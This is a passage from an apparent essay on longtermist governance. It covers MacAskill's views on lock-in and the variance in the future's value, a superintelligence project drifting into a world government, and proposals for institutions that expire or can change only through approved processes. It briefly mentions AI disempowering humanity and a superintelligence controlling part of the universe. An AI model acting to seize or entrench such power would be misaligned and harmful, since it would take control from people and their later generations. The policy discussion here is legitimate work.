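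In this scenario, competition determines the future, rather than any machine's decision. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked and the owners were all decent people who were afraid of falling behind. Giving the first superintelligence good goals would help only if it was also powerful enough to limit the competition.

### Better futures, given survival

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, one of his Better Futures essays, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possibilities differ in value, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from things other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity, such as a dictatorship or the way people divide up space.

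MacAskill thinks lock-in is reasonably likely, but he still attributes two-thirds of the variance to later centuries. If he were sure that a superintelligence would arrive this century and decide everything, he would attribute almost none to them. His view is therefore consistent with a first superintelligence that might be decisive, or might settle only some important questions.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, also rejects the idea that the future must be either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. Different groups may end up with different shares of the universe, and some may use theirs much better than others. A superintelligence that controlled a third of the universe would greatly affect the long-run future but would not be the arbiter of all of it.

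*How to make the future better* considers a case closer to the original claim. If AI improves very quickly, the project that controls superintelligence might gradually become a world government, even if nobody planned it. The rules its founders wrote for a research project could then determine who holds power indefinitely, so who sits on the project's board and how they can be outvoted might matter as much as the superintelligence's goals.

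MacAskill suggests that important new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began in the 1960s under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started to negotiate permanent agreements five years later.

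A ruler who controlled the army and wanted to stay in power could ignore an expiry date, but machines able to enforce a constitution forever could also enforce its expiry. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. This would permanently protect the right of later generations to disagree with its founders.
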